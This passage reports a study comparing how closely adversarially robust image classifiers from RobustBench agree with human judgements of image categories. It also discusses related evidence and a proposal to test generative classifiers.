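The researchers also tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench, which had not been used to make the pictures. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The study's design did not force this gap. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree measurably more with people, so a higher RobustBench score does not indicate more human-like categories.

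The study included no standard models, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to people. Other evidence suggests that it does. Image changes computed on robust networks affect people far more than those computed on standard networks, and in a 2020 experiment that Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to side with robust networks on pictures that the two kinds of network classified differently. A large difference between robust networks and people remains. The high dimension of class regions in even the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues measured is further evidence of this. Reznik and colleagues propose trying generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like instead of only how to tell the classes apart. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, generative models predicted people's choices better than purely discriminative ones, but nobody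 has yet tested whether their category boundaries are closer to people's on ImageNet.
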